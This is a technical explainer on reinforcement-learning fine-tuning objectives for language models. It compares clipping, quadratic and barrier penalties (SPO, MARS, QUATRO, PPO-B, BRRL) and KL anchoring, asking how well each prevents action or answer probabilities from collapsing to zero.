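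Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace GRPO's clip with the same penalty. They say that scaling the penalty by |A| permits proportionally larger updates for larger advantages. The ratio does move proportionally faster when the advantage is larger, but it settles at the same point regardless of the advantage's size.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) introduced the multi-agent version, MASPO, whose penalty also has the coefficient |A|/(2ε).

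### Can a large negative advantage overpower the penalty?

Wijesundara and colleagues argue that an action's probability can still collapse under a quadratic penalty. The quantity (r − 1)² is only 1 when the probability reaches zero (r = 0), so a large negative advantage could outweigh the penalty and keep lowering the probability. They designed their barrier penalty partly to rule this out.

Their argument is correct for a penalty α·(r − 1)² with a fixed coefficient α. The surrogate r·A − α·(r − 1)² then has its maximum at

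r = 1 − |A| / (2α)

for negative A, as long as this is positive. The optimum moves down as the advantage grows and reaches zero when |A| = 2α. With α = 2.5, it is at 0.8 for A = −1, at 0.6 for A = −2, and at zero for A = −5 or anything more negative. Advantages of this size do occur. In GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, the only wrong answer in a group of G gets an advantage of −√(G − 1), which is −2.6 in a group of 8 but −7.9 in a group of 64.

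MASPO's coefficient, however, grows with the size of the advantage. Wijesundara and colleagues write it as |A|/(2ε), so a larger |A| strengthens the penalty and the term r·A by the same factor. When A is negative, moving from r = 1 to r = 0 gains |A| from r·A but adds a penalty of |A|/(2ε). With ε = 0.2, the added penalty is 2.5 times the gain, however large |A| is. A finite penalty keeps the optimum away from zero if it grows with the advantage in this way and ε is below 1.

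Conflicting scores for the same action do not change this. If a batch contains the same action in the same situation several times, the combined surrogate has its maximum at

r = 1 + ε · (sum of A) / (sum of |A|)

which always lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a teammate's mistakes give one sample of an agent's action an advantage of −3, while another sample gets +1. With ε = 0.2, the optimum is at r = 0.9. The noisy advantages that motivate the argument against MASPO therefore cannot make zero probability optimal for that action by themselves.

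### A pull that fades near zero

A weaker version of the objection survives. An optimum at 0.8 protects a probability only if the pull toward it is strong enough to resist other influences. The restoring force, the upward push on log r, is r times the slope. For SPO with A = −1 and ε = 0.2, it equals

r·(4 − 5r)

The table compares it with the forces from the other surrogates for the same advantage and ε. Negative numbers mean the sample pushes its own probability down.

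| r | r·A | PPO clipping | Rollback (0.3) | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

For ratios below 1, SPO's corrective force is strongest at r = 0.4, where it reaches 0.8. The force shrinks as r falls further, and is roughly 4r near zero. Zhang and colleagues criticize SPO because its corrective slope grows without bound, so a single extreme sample can dominate a batch, but this applies only to ratios far above 1. Below the range, the slope in r never exceeds 4·|A|, and the force on a rare action's logit approaches zero.

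Suppose that other samples push log r down with a constant strength of 0.35. This balances SPO's upward push where r·(4 − 5r) = 0.35, which happens at r = 0.7 and r = 0.1. From any ratio above 0.1, the action settles at 0.7. Below 0.1, the outside push is stronger, and the gap widens as the ratio falls, so the probability keeps falling toward zero. If the outside push is stronger than 0.8, SPO can't stabilize the action at any ratio. Real pushes vary during training, but the example shows how one bad step past a threshold can turn a stable ratio into a collapsing one. Clipping has no such threshold, because any lasting downward push is enough to cause collapse.

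Loose limits weaken the restoring force much further. Wijesundara and colleagues also tested a version of MASPO in which tuning could set the lower optimum as low as 0.1. With the optimum at 0.1 and A = −1, the restoring force is r·(0.1 − r)/0.9, which never exceeds 0.003. In their air-combat runs, the smallest ratios under this version declined while the largest spiked. They attribute the decline to the penalty's finite resistance near zero. A restoring force that fades near zero would produce this pattern even though the penalty's optimum stays above zero.

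### When actions compete for probability

As with r·A, SPO's optimum for one sample can differ from its optimum for a whole batch. Suppose "so", "but" and "yet" have old probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and advantages of +0.1, −1 and −0.01, and that every sample of a token gets the same advantage. Averaged over the old policy's samples, SPO's objective is highest when their probabilities are 0.930, 0.070 and 0. "Yet" loses all its probability, while "but" keeps 78 percent of its probability even though its advantage is a hundred times as negative.

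This happens because the term for "so" increases until r = 1.2, which r cannot reach, so making "so" more likely always helps. The penalty for taking that probability from "yet" is tiny because the coefficient is proportional to |A|, which is very small for "yet". This scaling protects actions with large negative advantages but not those with very small advantages.

Noisy scores restore the protection. If samples of "yet" scored either +1 or −1 and still averaged −0.01, the average of |A| would be 1, and the best ratio for "yet" would be 0.98. The actions at risk are those that consistently score close to the baseline. PPO does worse on the original numbers, because its clipped objective is highest when "so" has probability 1 and both other tokens have probability zero.

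### Results in training

SPO does control the overall size of the changes. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, its highest batch average of |r − 1| stayed below 0.2 on all six robotics tasks, with both three-layer and seven-layer networks. With seven layers, SPO earned higher returns than PPO on every task. With three layers, PPO earned more on three of the six tasks, and on those three PPO's ratios had also stayed under control. The penalty therefore helped most where clipping did not limit the ratios.

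The multi-agent results are mixed. Selmonaj and colleagues' MASPO agents won 83 percent of simulated ten-against-ten air battles, compared with 80 percent for agents trained with multi-agent PPO. The gap was 5 percentage points in five-against-five battles and 2 points in three-against-three. Wijesundara and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments. MASPO scored much higher than multi-agent PPO in a warehouse task (0.60 against 0.36 on a normalized scale) but well below it in a maze exploration task (0.34 against 0.49). These performance comparisons don't show whether either method preserved the probabilities of useful actions.

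Çağatan and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a training set of 7,500 maths problems. They varied the number of training passes over each batch of answers from 1 to 16. With GRPO's clipping, the share of ratios outside the range rose with the number of passes. Performance collapsed at 8 passes for the 1.5B and 3B base models and at 16 for the 7B model. With the quadratic penalty, rewards rose more slowly at first, but fewer ratios left the range and none of the three models collapsed at 8 passes. At 16 passes, the 3B model remained stable but the 1.5B and 7B models broke down.

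Final accuracy on competition-style maths was similar under both methods, but the 1.5B and 7B models trained with the penalty did worse on school-level problems. Çağatan and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction-following, since these models more often left answers unfinished or used the wrong language. The penalty did allow more reuse before training broke down. However, the share of ratios outside the range counts both rises and falls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the breakdowns at 16 passes involved token probabilities falling toward zero.

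## Which penalties make zero probability impossible to prefer?

SPO can place the optimum for a badly scored sample at a ratio of r = 0.8, but its restoring force fades as r approaches zero. A barrier penalty grows without limit as r approaches zero, and most barriers still exert a restoring force after r has fallen far. Among penalties that place the optimum at 0.8, the restoring force at r = 0.01 ranges from 0.04 to 178.

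### What a barrier is

The term "barrier" comes from interior-point methods, which solve constrained optimization problems. Suppose the task is to minimize f(x) while keeping c(x) ≥ 0. An exterior penalty is zero while the constraint holds and grows once x violates it, so the solution often ends up slightly outside the allowed region. An interior penalty, or barrier, is smooth inside the region and grows to infinity at its edge, so the solution always stays inside. The most common barrier is −μ·log c(x), where μ is a positive weight. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) applied the barrier idea to PPO.

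Zeng and Zhang give the example of minimizing x between 1 and 2. With a barrier at each end, the function to minimize is

x − μ·log(x − 1) − μ·log(2 − x)

Without the barriers, the minimum is at the edge, x = 1. With μ = 0.01, it is at about 1.01. A smaller μ moves the minimum closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

For probability collapse, the constraint is r > 0, and possible barriers include the logarithmic barrier −log r and the reciprocal 1/r. Subtracting the logarithmic barrier, with weight α, from the surrogate of a badly scored sample (A < 0) gives r·A + α·log r, which is highest at r = α/|A|. An interior-point method would gradually shrink α to approach the constrained optimum, but here that optimum is the collapsed ratio r = 0, so α must not shrink to zero if the barrier is to prevent collapse.

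### The test: value and restoring force

Most of the penalties in this section fit the form

r·A − α·ψ(r)

where ψ is zero at r = 1 and α is its weight. The restoring force of this surrogate is

r·(A − α·ψ′(r))

A penalty is a barrier if ψ(r) grows without limit as r approaches zero. The surrogate then falls to minus infinity, so r = 0 can't be optimal for any finite advantage.

On a graph of the penalty's own upward force against log r, the area under the curve from a low ratio to r = 1 equals α·ψ at that ratio. The curve extends infinitely far to the left, because log r goes to minus infinity as r approaches zero. If the penalty is finite at r = 0, the total area is finite, so the force has to fade to zero. A barrier has infinite total area, which usually means that its force persists. Exceptions include log(1 + |log r|), which grows without limit but so slowly that its force still fades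 to zero.

A penalty can also keep the optimum above zero without being a barrier. SPO does this by scaling its weight with |A|, and r·log r does it because its slope becomes infinite at r = 0, although its value stays finite. Ruling out zero as the optimum for one sample is therefore a weak requirement, and how well a ratio withstands pressure from other samples depends on the restoring force.

### How MARS is built

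Wijesundara and colleagues call their method Multi-Agent Ratio Symmetry, or MARS. They set three requirements for the penalty:

- It is smooth at every positive r, so samples far from r = 1 still provide a gradient.
- It grows without limit as r approaches zero.
- It satisfies ψ(r) = ψ(1/r), so halving a probability costs as much as doubling it.

SPO's penalty, (r − 1)², fails the last two. It is only 1 at r = 0, and it charges 0.25 for halving a probability but 1 for doubling it. To make it symmetric, Wijesundara and colleagues take the geometric mean of its values at r and at 1/r. The value at 1/r is

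(1/r − 1)² = (r − 1)² / r²

Multiplying this by (r − 1)² and taking the square root gives

ψ(r) = (r − 1)² / r = r + 1/r − 2

The MARS penalty divides (r − 1)² by r, so it is 0.5 at both r = 0.5 and r = 2. Near r = 1, the division changes little, and the penalty is still roughly quadratic. At r = 0.01, (r − 1)² is 0.98, while the MARS penalty is 98.

Wijesundara and colleagues acknowledge that many penalties could meet their three requirements. One is the squared log-ratio, (log r)², which is also roughly quadratic near r = 1. They chose the geometric mean partly because it keeps MARS directly comparable with MASPO, the multi-agent version of SPO.

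With this penalty, the slope of the surrogate in r is

A − α + α/r²

They prove in Proposition 3.1 that as r approaches zero, the surrogate falls to minus infinity and its slope rises to plus infinity. Near zero, r·A and α·r vanish while −α/r falls without limit, and in the slope, α/r² outweighs any finite A. Zero is therefore never the optimum for a single sample, and the gradient close to zero always points toward larger r.

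Proposition 3.2 says that MARS has no flat region like the one clipping creates. Setting the slope to zero gives

r = √( α / (α − A) )

This has one solution when α is greater than A and none otherwise, so the gradient vanishes at no more than one ratio.

The formula also shows that the barrier always limits decreases in r, but not increases. If A is positive and larger than α, the surrogate keeps rising as r grows, so limiting increases requires a large enough α. Both propositions describe the surrogate of a single sample. Wijesundara and colleagues state that the propositions don't guarantee that a neural network will converge or that the whole policy will improve steadily.

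### Setting the weight from a target ratio

The user of MARS chooses a target ratio below 1 for negative advantages and another above 1 for positive ones. Setting the slope to zero at the target gives the weight

α = A / (1 − 1/r_target²)

For a target of 0.8, α is 1.78·|A|. For a target of 1.25, it is 2.78·A, which is always larger than A and so prevents the unlimited rise.

Because the weight grows with |A|, the optimal ratio stays at the target however large the advantage is. With α fixed at 1.78, it would be 0.8 for A = −1, 0.39 for A = −10 and 0.13 for A = −100. So a barrier with a fixed weight rules out zero but still allows a very low ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a penalty should scale with |A|, so that the size of the rewards doesn't change the limit.

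SPO and MASPO already scale their weights this way, so Proposition 3.1 does not distinguish MARS from them in practice. The methods differ in how strongly they return a fallen ratio to the target.

This difference is greatest when the target is loose. With a target of 0.1 and A = −1, the MARS weight is only 0.01, but the restoring force is about 1 at r = 0.01 and 10 at r = 0.001. The quadratic penalty with the same target never exceeds 0.003.

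The barrier also helps when actions compete for probability. In the earlier example with advantages of +0.1 for "so", −1 for "but" and −0.01 for "yet", SPO's optimum for the whole batch left "yet" at zero. With MARS and targets of 0.8 and 1.2, the optimum is 0.925 for "so", 0.071 for "but" and 0.004 for "yet". "Yet" keeps 40 percent of its probability, since even a barrier with a tiny weight is infinite at zero probability. The barrier provides no protection when the advantage is exactly zero, because Wijesundara and colleagues then set its weight to zero or skip the sample.

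### Five penalties with the same optimum

The table compares five penalties for A = −1, each weighted to put the optimum at r = 0.8. At r = 1, all five surrogates push down with a force of 1. The last column gives the time a ratio takes to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in the idealized case from earlier, where log r changes at a rate equal to the force.

| Penalty ψ(r) | Weight α | Cost at r = 0 | Force at 0.6 | Force at 0.1 | Force at 0.01 | Recovery time |
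|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r − 1)², as in SPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 26 |
| r·log r − r + 1 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 7.1 |
| r − 1 − log r | 4 | infinite | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.95 | 1.2 |
| (log r)² | 1.79 | infinite | 1.2 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 0.56 |
| r + 1/r − 2, as in MARS | 1.78 | infinite | 1.3 | 17.5 | 178 | 0.32 |

The choice of penalty matters little if ratios rarely fall below 0.6, because at r = 0.6 the strongest force is only about twice the weakest. But at r = 0.01, the MARS force is about 4,500 times the quadratic's.

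The penalty in the second row is r·log r − r + 1, where the −r + 1 makes its minimum zero, at r = 1. Its restoring force shrinks to zero as r does, even though its slope in r becomes infinite. The force is the slope multiplied by r, and the slope grows only as fast as |log r|.

The logarithmic barrier, r − 1 − log r, falls between penalties whose force fades as r approaches zero and those whose force keeps growing. Its force is 4 − 5r, which levels off at 4. If other samples push log r down with a constant strength of 5, this barrier can't stop the fall. The squared log-ratio stops it at r = 0.23 and MARS at r = 0.30. With those two penalties, no constant push can drive the ratio to zero. The squared log-ratio responds more gradually than MARS because its force grows in proportion to |log r| rather than 1/r.

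The recovery times assume that training moves continuously, but real updates have a finite size, so a force of 178 can push a ratio well past its target.

All these numbers also depend on the penalized term being r·A. If it is A·log r instead, the logarithmic barrier may no longer rule out zero probability. As r approaches zero, the surrogate is about (A + α)·log r, which rises without limit when |A| is larger than α. Both (log r)² and 1/r grow faster than |log r|, so they still rule out zero.

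### The divergence behind each penalty

Averaging a penalty over samples from the old policy often gives a known measure of the distance between two policies. For MARS, the average of r is 1, because the current policy's probabilities sum to one. The average of 1/r is the sum of π_old²/π over all actions. The average penalty is therefore

Σ π_old² / π − 1 = Σ (π_old − π)² / π

This is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π_old‖π), where χ²(p‖q) is the sum of (p − q)²/q. Yao and colleagues do the same calculation for SPO's penalty and get the divergence in the opposite order, χ²(π‖π_old), weighted by the size of each action's advantage, |A|. MARS also scales its penalty with |A|, so its average has similar weights. The table omits these weights.

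| Penalty | Average over old samples | If an action's probability reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| (r − 1)² | χ²(π‖π_old) | finite |
| r·log r − r + 1 | KL(π‖π_old) | finite |
| r − 1 − log r | KL(π_old‖π) | infinite |
| r + 1/r − 2 | χ²(π_old‖π) | infinite |
| (log r)² | no standard divergence | infinite |

The barriers are in the divergences that take the old policy as their first argument. These divergences become infinite when the current policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy could take. The K3 estimator, a common way to estimate a KL divergence, uses the same function as the logarithmic barrier but applies it to a different ratio.

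Suppose the probability of "yet" falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The token then contributes 0.98 to χ²(π_old‖π) but only 0.0098 to χ²(π‖π_old). If its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 instead, the two contributions are swapped. The MARS penalty for a sample of "yet" is 98 in both cases, but the old policy samples "yet" a hundred times as often when its probability starts at 0.01. The penalty is therefore symmetric between halving and doubling for each sample, but on average it penalizes falls much more than rises.

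Wijesundara and colleagues point to earlier work on these divergences. In 2018, Belousov and Peters studied policy improvement under a family of divergences that includes one proportional to the MARS penalty, and AlphaPPO later used another such family. MARS adds a separate weight for each sample, set from that sample's advantage and the target ratio.

The averages in the table are taken over all actions, but a batch contains only some of them. A barrier on sampled ratios therefore doesn't protect unsampled actions, and neither does clipping.

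Yao and colleagues want a rare token's probability to be able to change by a large factor. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 but moves very little probability, and they argue that penalties on the ratio restrict such tokens too much. Their method, DRPO, multiplies SPO's penalty by the sampled token's old probability. For a negative advantage, the optimum is then at

π = π_old − δ

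where δ is the allowed change in probability. With δ = 0.2, "so" has its optimum at 0.70. For "yet", the formula gives −0.19, so the best possible value is zero. DRPO therefore offers no protection from zero to badly scored tokens whose old probability is below δ.

### Squared log-ratios and KL limits

Several methods for language models use the squared log-ratio. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, analyse the per-sample surrogate

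A·log π − (β/2)·(log r)²

where β is the weight of the penalty and r is the ratio for a whole answer. They show that maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing (β·log r − A)². Two existing methods, A\*-PO and OAPL, do this with a particular choice of advantage. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes a similar regression, which fits the log-ratio to a target computed from the rewards.

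For one sample, the optimum is at r = exp(A/β). This is never zero, but unlike the MARS target, it falls as the advantage becomes more negative. If β is set so that A = −1 gives r = 0.8, then A = −5 gives r = 0.33.

For a whole set of answers, Sakhi and colleagues show that the ratio of each answer at the optimum satisfies

log r + τ·r = A/β

where τ is the same for every answer to a question and makes the probabilities sum to one. Every answer keeps some probability. In the earlier example of three complete answers with rewards 1, 0 and 1, training on A·log π with the mean reward as baseline eventually removed "yet", although it was correct. With the squared penalty and β = 1, the optimum is instead 0.954 for "so", 0.036 for "but" and 0.011 for "yet". The wrong answer keeps about 40 percent of its old probability, and the rare correct answer gains slightly.

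This protects whole answers but not individual tokens, because the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If one token's ratio falls to r = 0.01 while the ratios of a hundred others each rise by about 5 percent, the answer's ratio stays near 1.

Whether (log r)² acts as a barrier also depends on which policy generates the samples. It remains a barrier on stored samples, but not on samples from the current policy. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that, on samples from the current policy, the gradient of a squared log-ratio estimator equals, on average, the gradient of the true KL divergence with the current policy as its first argument. An action is sampled less often as its probability falls, so the average force becomes that of r·log r, which vanishes as r approaches zero.

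Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, start from a limit on KL(π‖π_old) for each question. The policy with the highest expected reward within that limit is

π\* = π_old · exp(A), with A = (R − μ)/λ − 1

where R is the reward, μ makes the probabilities sum to one and λ depends on how tight the limit is. Training moves the model toward π\* by reducing KL(π‖π\*). On samples from the old policy, each answer contributes r·(A − log r). Lee and colleagues treat log r as a constant when they differentiate this term, so the restoring force is also

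r·(A − log r)

QUATRO therefore belongs with r·log r rather than the squared log-ratio. Its force is zero at the target ratio, r = exp(A), and pushes r back toward the target from both sides, but the push is much weaker from below. If the target is 0.8, the downward push at r = 8 is 18.4, while the upward push at r = 0.08 is 0.18. Lee and colleagues call this correction symmetric, which is true of its direction but not its strength.

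The target ratio itself can also be low. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a KL limit of 0.1, the loosest tested, the paper's formulas give wrong answers a target of 0.56 when four of eight answers are right, and 0.07 when seven are right. Removing a rare answer changes KL(π‖π_old) very little, so the limit allows its probability to fall by a much larger proportion.

### A logarithm on a distance limit

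Zeng and Zhang put their barrier at the edge of a distance limit instead of at r = 0. Their method, PPO-B, starts from

r·A + μ·log(δ − KL)

where δ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the old and current policies. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the divergence approaches δ.

Whether this also prevents collapse depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Zeng and Zhang use KL(π_old‖π) in the constraint but KL(π‖π_old) in the barrier. With δ = 0.05, a limit on KL(π_old‖π) would keep the ratio of "yet" above about 0.0025 if the other tokens shared the lost probability in proportion to their old probabilities. A limit on KL(π‖π_old) would allow "yet" to reach zero, since removing it adds only 0.01 to the divergence.

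For their experiments, they replaced the KL divergence with a distance based on the sampled action's probability:

r·A + μ·log( δ − (√π − √π_old)² )

PPO-B contains a true barrier, but it gives rare actions almost no protection. Its experiments used μ = 1 and δ = 0.5. When an action's probability falls to zero, this squared distance equals its old probability, so the barrier rules out zero only for actions whose old probability is at least 0.5. "So", at 0.90, can't fall below about 0.058. For "yet", the distance never exceeds 0.01, well below the limit of 0.5, and removing "yet" completely adds only about 0.02 to the penalty. With A = −1, the optimum for "yet" is at r = 0.0004.

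### Bounded Ratio RL

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, require the ratio of every action to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. To find the best policy within these bounds, they subtract λ·H(r) from the objective, where λ is a positive weight and

H(r) = (r − 1 + ε)·log(r − 1 + ε) + (1 + ε − r)·log(1 + ε − r)

H stays finite at the bounds, although they describe it as providing log barriers. With ε = 0.2, it rises by only 0.28 between r = 1 and either bound, but its slope becomes infinite at the bounds. H is the sum of two x·log x terms, one for each bound, where x is the distance from r to that bound. Near the bounds, it therefore behaves as r·log r does near zero.

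The infinite slope is enough to keep the optimum strictly inside the bounds. Let Q be the expected return from an action and m a number that makes the probabilities in a given situation sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q − m = λ·log( (r − 1 + ε) / (1 + ε − r) )

Dividing by λ, taking exponentials and solving for r gives

r = 1 + ε·tanh( (Q − m) / 2λ )

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, r stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and Q − m = −1, r is 0.85 for λ = 0.5 and almost exactly 0.8 for λ = 0.1. As λ shrinks, r moves toward the upper bound for better actions and toward the lower bound for worse ones, with m close to the median of Q. For a very common action, r may have to stay between the bounds. In the running example, if "so" is the best token and λ is very small, "but" and "yet" fall to 0.8 of their old probabilities and "so" rises only from 0.90 to 0.92.

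On paper, this solution also protects tokens that happen to be missing from the batch, because the bounds apply to every action. A neural network can't usually reproduce the solution exactly, so Ao and colleagues train it to come close. For each sample, the loss is essentially

|A| · |r − r\*|

where r\* is the ratio from the tanh formula. H serves only to derive r\* and doesn't appear in the loss, which therefore contains no barrier. With A = −1 and r\* = 0.8, the loss at r = 0 is just 0.8. Below the target, the restoring force equals r, so at r = 0.01 it is 0.01, a quarter of the quadratic penalty's. This is the rollback idea from *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* with a steeper slope.

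Ao and colleagues also solve the problem for bounds that are not symmetric around 1. If the lower bound is zero and λ shrinks toward zero, the best policy typically gives the maximum ratio to every action whose value exceeds a threshold and removes the others. Even the exact solution prevents collapse only if the lower bound is above zero.

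## Do limits on each update protect probabilities over a whole run?

A barrier on the probability ratio r stops an action's probability from falling far below its value under the old policy. But the old policy is replaced with each new batch, so the barrier sets no lower limit on the probability over a whole run. If r settles at 0.8 in each round, the action's probability falls a thousandfold in 31 rounds. Lasting protection depends on what the training is anchored to, and on whether the pull toward that anchor persists once an action is rare.

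### How small steps add up

Suppose "yet" starts at a probability of 0.01 and gets a bad score in every round. With MARS and a target ratio of 0.8, each round reduces its probability to about 0.8 times the previous value, so after 31 rounds it is about 0.00001. The barrier does little to prevent this because the ratio starts again from 1 in each round. Before weighting, the MARS penalty for a step to r = 0.8 is 0.05, so the penalties for 31 such steps total 1.55. The penalty for the same fall within one round would be about 1,000.

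The figure of 31 rounds assumes that "yet" appears in every batch. If the model reaches this point in a text 1,000 times per batch, "yet" appears about ten times in the first batch, but only about once per batch after ten rounds. From then on, many batches don't include "yet", so its own bad scores lower its probability less often. The barrier doesn't act on "yet" in those batches either, and its probability can still fall when the probability of "so" or "but" rises.

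A lost probability is harder to restore than it was to lose. With an upper target of 1.2 times the old probability in each round, "yet" needs 38 well-scored rounds to climb from 0.00001 back to 0.01. Before the first of those rounds, the model must write "yet", which happens about once in 100,000 attempts.

### Losing the best answer while reward rises

An answer can also fade over many updates without ever getting a bad score. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They measure how well a policy covers the best answers by

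C(π) = average over questions x of 1 / π(best answers to x)

For one question, C is the average number of answers the model must generate to get a best one, so lower is better. A few questions on which the model almost never gives a best answer can dominate the average of C across questions. If a model gives a best answer half the time on 99 questions and once in 100,000 attempts on the hundredth, that average is about 1,000.

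Their Theorem 2.1 concerns a single question and a policy with one free logit per answer. Training is REINFORCE with the exact average gradient, so there is no sampling noise and no stale data. It may include a penalty β·KL(π‖base), where "base" is the model before fine-tuning and β can have any value, including zero. Let κ be the shortfall from the maximum reward that training must reach and then maintain. For every κ up to 1/64, there is a problem with these properties:

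- The base model gives the best answer one time in six, so C starts at 6.
- At some point during training, C exceeds exp(1/(4√κ))/7.
- With a learning rate η of at most 1/5, training needs at least exp(1/(4√κ))/(630·η·√κ) steps.

With κ = 0.001, the probability of the best answer falls from 1 in 6 to less than 1 in 380. With κ = 0.0001, it falls below 1 in 10 billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps even at the highest learning rate allowed. Expected reward rises the whole time the probability is falling.

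The problem for κ = 0.001 has 1,002 possible answers. The gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.499.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | First push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.167 | +0.084 |
| Second-best | 0.997 | 0.333 | +0.166 |
| Each of 1,000 worthless answers | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.00025 |

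Updates raise the second-best answer's logit about twice as much as the best answer's, because the model gives the second-best answer twice as often. This makes it more common still, and its lead grows. The logits of the worthless answers barely move, so these answers, like the best one, lose probability mainly because the second-best answer's logit rises. Huang and colleagues prove that, during the collapse, the best answer is never more than about four times as likely as all the worthless answers combined. It therefore nearly vanishes along with them, while the average reward climbs toward 0.997. The remaining gap of 0.003 favours the best answer, but by then that answer is so rare that updates barely raise its logit.

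Limits on individual updates would not have prevented the collapse. The bounds in the proof imply that no answer's probability changes by more than about 4 percent in any step of the collapse. If each step uses a fresh batch, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 never takes effect, and a ratio barrier adds almost no penalty.

The penalty β·KL(π‖base) measures the policy's whole distance from the base model, but it does little to restore an answer that has become rare. It has to be weak, or it would hold the policy too close to the base model to reach the required reward. In this problem, β can be at most 3κ/log 4, or about 0.002. Suppose the best answer has become 1,000 times rarer than the second-best. The penalty then adds about 0.013 to the best answer's advantage of 0.003, but the push on its logit is this sum times a probability of about 0.001, or 0.000016. The push is this small because the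 penalty's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the fall in the answer's probability and is then multiplied by that probability.

The theorem shows that training can lose a useful answer even when the samples are fresh and the scores are correct. It applies to a problem built to be difficult, and it does not show how often such problems arise in training language models.

### Why resetting the reference can help

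The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose seems to do the opposite of protecting the base model's answers. At regular intervals, training replaces the reference policy with the latest policy, which removes the old anchor. In exchange, the penalty can be much stronger, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. They call this scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, or APMD. In each round, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty is

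π_new(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

where π_t is the current reference and R(y) the reward of answer y. Each probability gets a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, not on how common the answer is. The best answer gets the largest factor, so its share of the total can't fall.

In the problem above, with β = 1, one exact round raises the best answer's probability from 0.167 to 0.244 and the second-best's from 0.333 to 0.487. The second-best answer stays about twice as likely as the best instead of increasing its relative lead. After ten rounds, the worthless answers have almost disappeared and the best answer has probability 0.34. It then gains slowly on the second-best, and after about 460 rounds the shortfall in reward is 0.001.

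The benefit comes from nearly completing each round before resetting. At the start of a round, the policy equals the reference and the penalty has no gradient, so resetting after every gradient step would reduce the method to plain REINFORCE. An exact round of SPO would also preserve the best answer here, because both good answers have the same optimal ratio, 1.2. The worthless answer's optimal ratio is 0.8, so the round would move the probabilities of the best, second-best and worthless answers to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Taking only a few gradient steps toward that optimum would again favour the more common answer.

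Huang and colleagues compared the methods with exact gradients on a similar problem with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. It took 2,911 steps with a penalty about 30 times stronger and the reference reset every 100 steps. Resetting every 10 steps cut this to 520, the fastest of the five intervals they tried, from 1 to 100 steps.

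Real training can only approximate each round's target. Theorem 3.1 tolerates an error of

KL(π_(t+1)‖target) ≤ 1 / (64·C(base)·T²·log(eT))

where T is the number of rounds. The final shortfall in reward is then at most β·log(2·C(base))/T. For most questions, every policy along the way also gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did. With C(base) = 6, T = 100 and β = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.025 and the protection covers at least 79 percent of questions, but the error allowed per round is only about 0.00000005. The tolerance has to be small because a KL divergence in this order barely registers the loss of a rare answer.

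Huang and colleagues show that gradient steps can reach such precision when training adjusts a linear layer on top of frozen features and rewards are linear in the same features. In this setting, PPO with a KL penalty and resets, but without clipping, solves their hard problem in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/κ³ instead of exponentially. Clipping reduces the number of samples needed when ratios are large, but in their analysis it doesn't make the optimization easier. They prove similar results for squared-loss methods that also compare each new policy with the latest one, including a close variant of the method used to train the Kimi language models. The results don't cover A\*-PO because it keeps a fixed reference.

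The guarantee protects only the best answers, and only if the rewards are right. With β = 1, the probability of an answer with reward 0 falls by a factor of e each round relative to that of an answer with reward 1, with no lower limit. If the scoring program consistently marks a correct answer wrong, repeatedly resetting the reference will reduce that answer's probability further than a fixed reference would. The theory also treats a whole answer, rather than each token, as one action. Huang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, often without a KL penalty, which is far from solving each round almost exactly.

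### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

The usual way to keep a policy close to its reference is to add the penalty β·KL(π‖ref). Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, training instead approximates a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The optimal policy is proportional to ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), so every answer that the reference could give keeps some probability. However, the gradient can become too small to move the policy toward this optimum.

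For a softmax policy, the derivatives of the two KL divergences with respect to the logit z_i of action i are

∂KL(π‖ref)/∂z_i = π_i · ( log(π_i/ref_i) − KL(π‖ref) )

∂KL(ref‖π)/∂z_i = π_i − ref_i

The first divergence's pull on an action's logit has π_i as a factor because the divergence is an average over the current policy, which gives little weight to rare actions. As π_i approaches zero, the logarithm grows in magnitude, but π_i shrinks faster, so their product approaches zero. The second divergence is an average over the reference policy. It contains the term −ref_i·log π_i, whose weight ref_i stays the same however rare the action becomes, so the upward pull on the logit approaches β·ref_i as π_i approaches zero.

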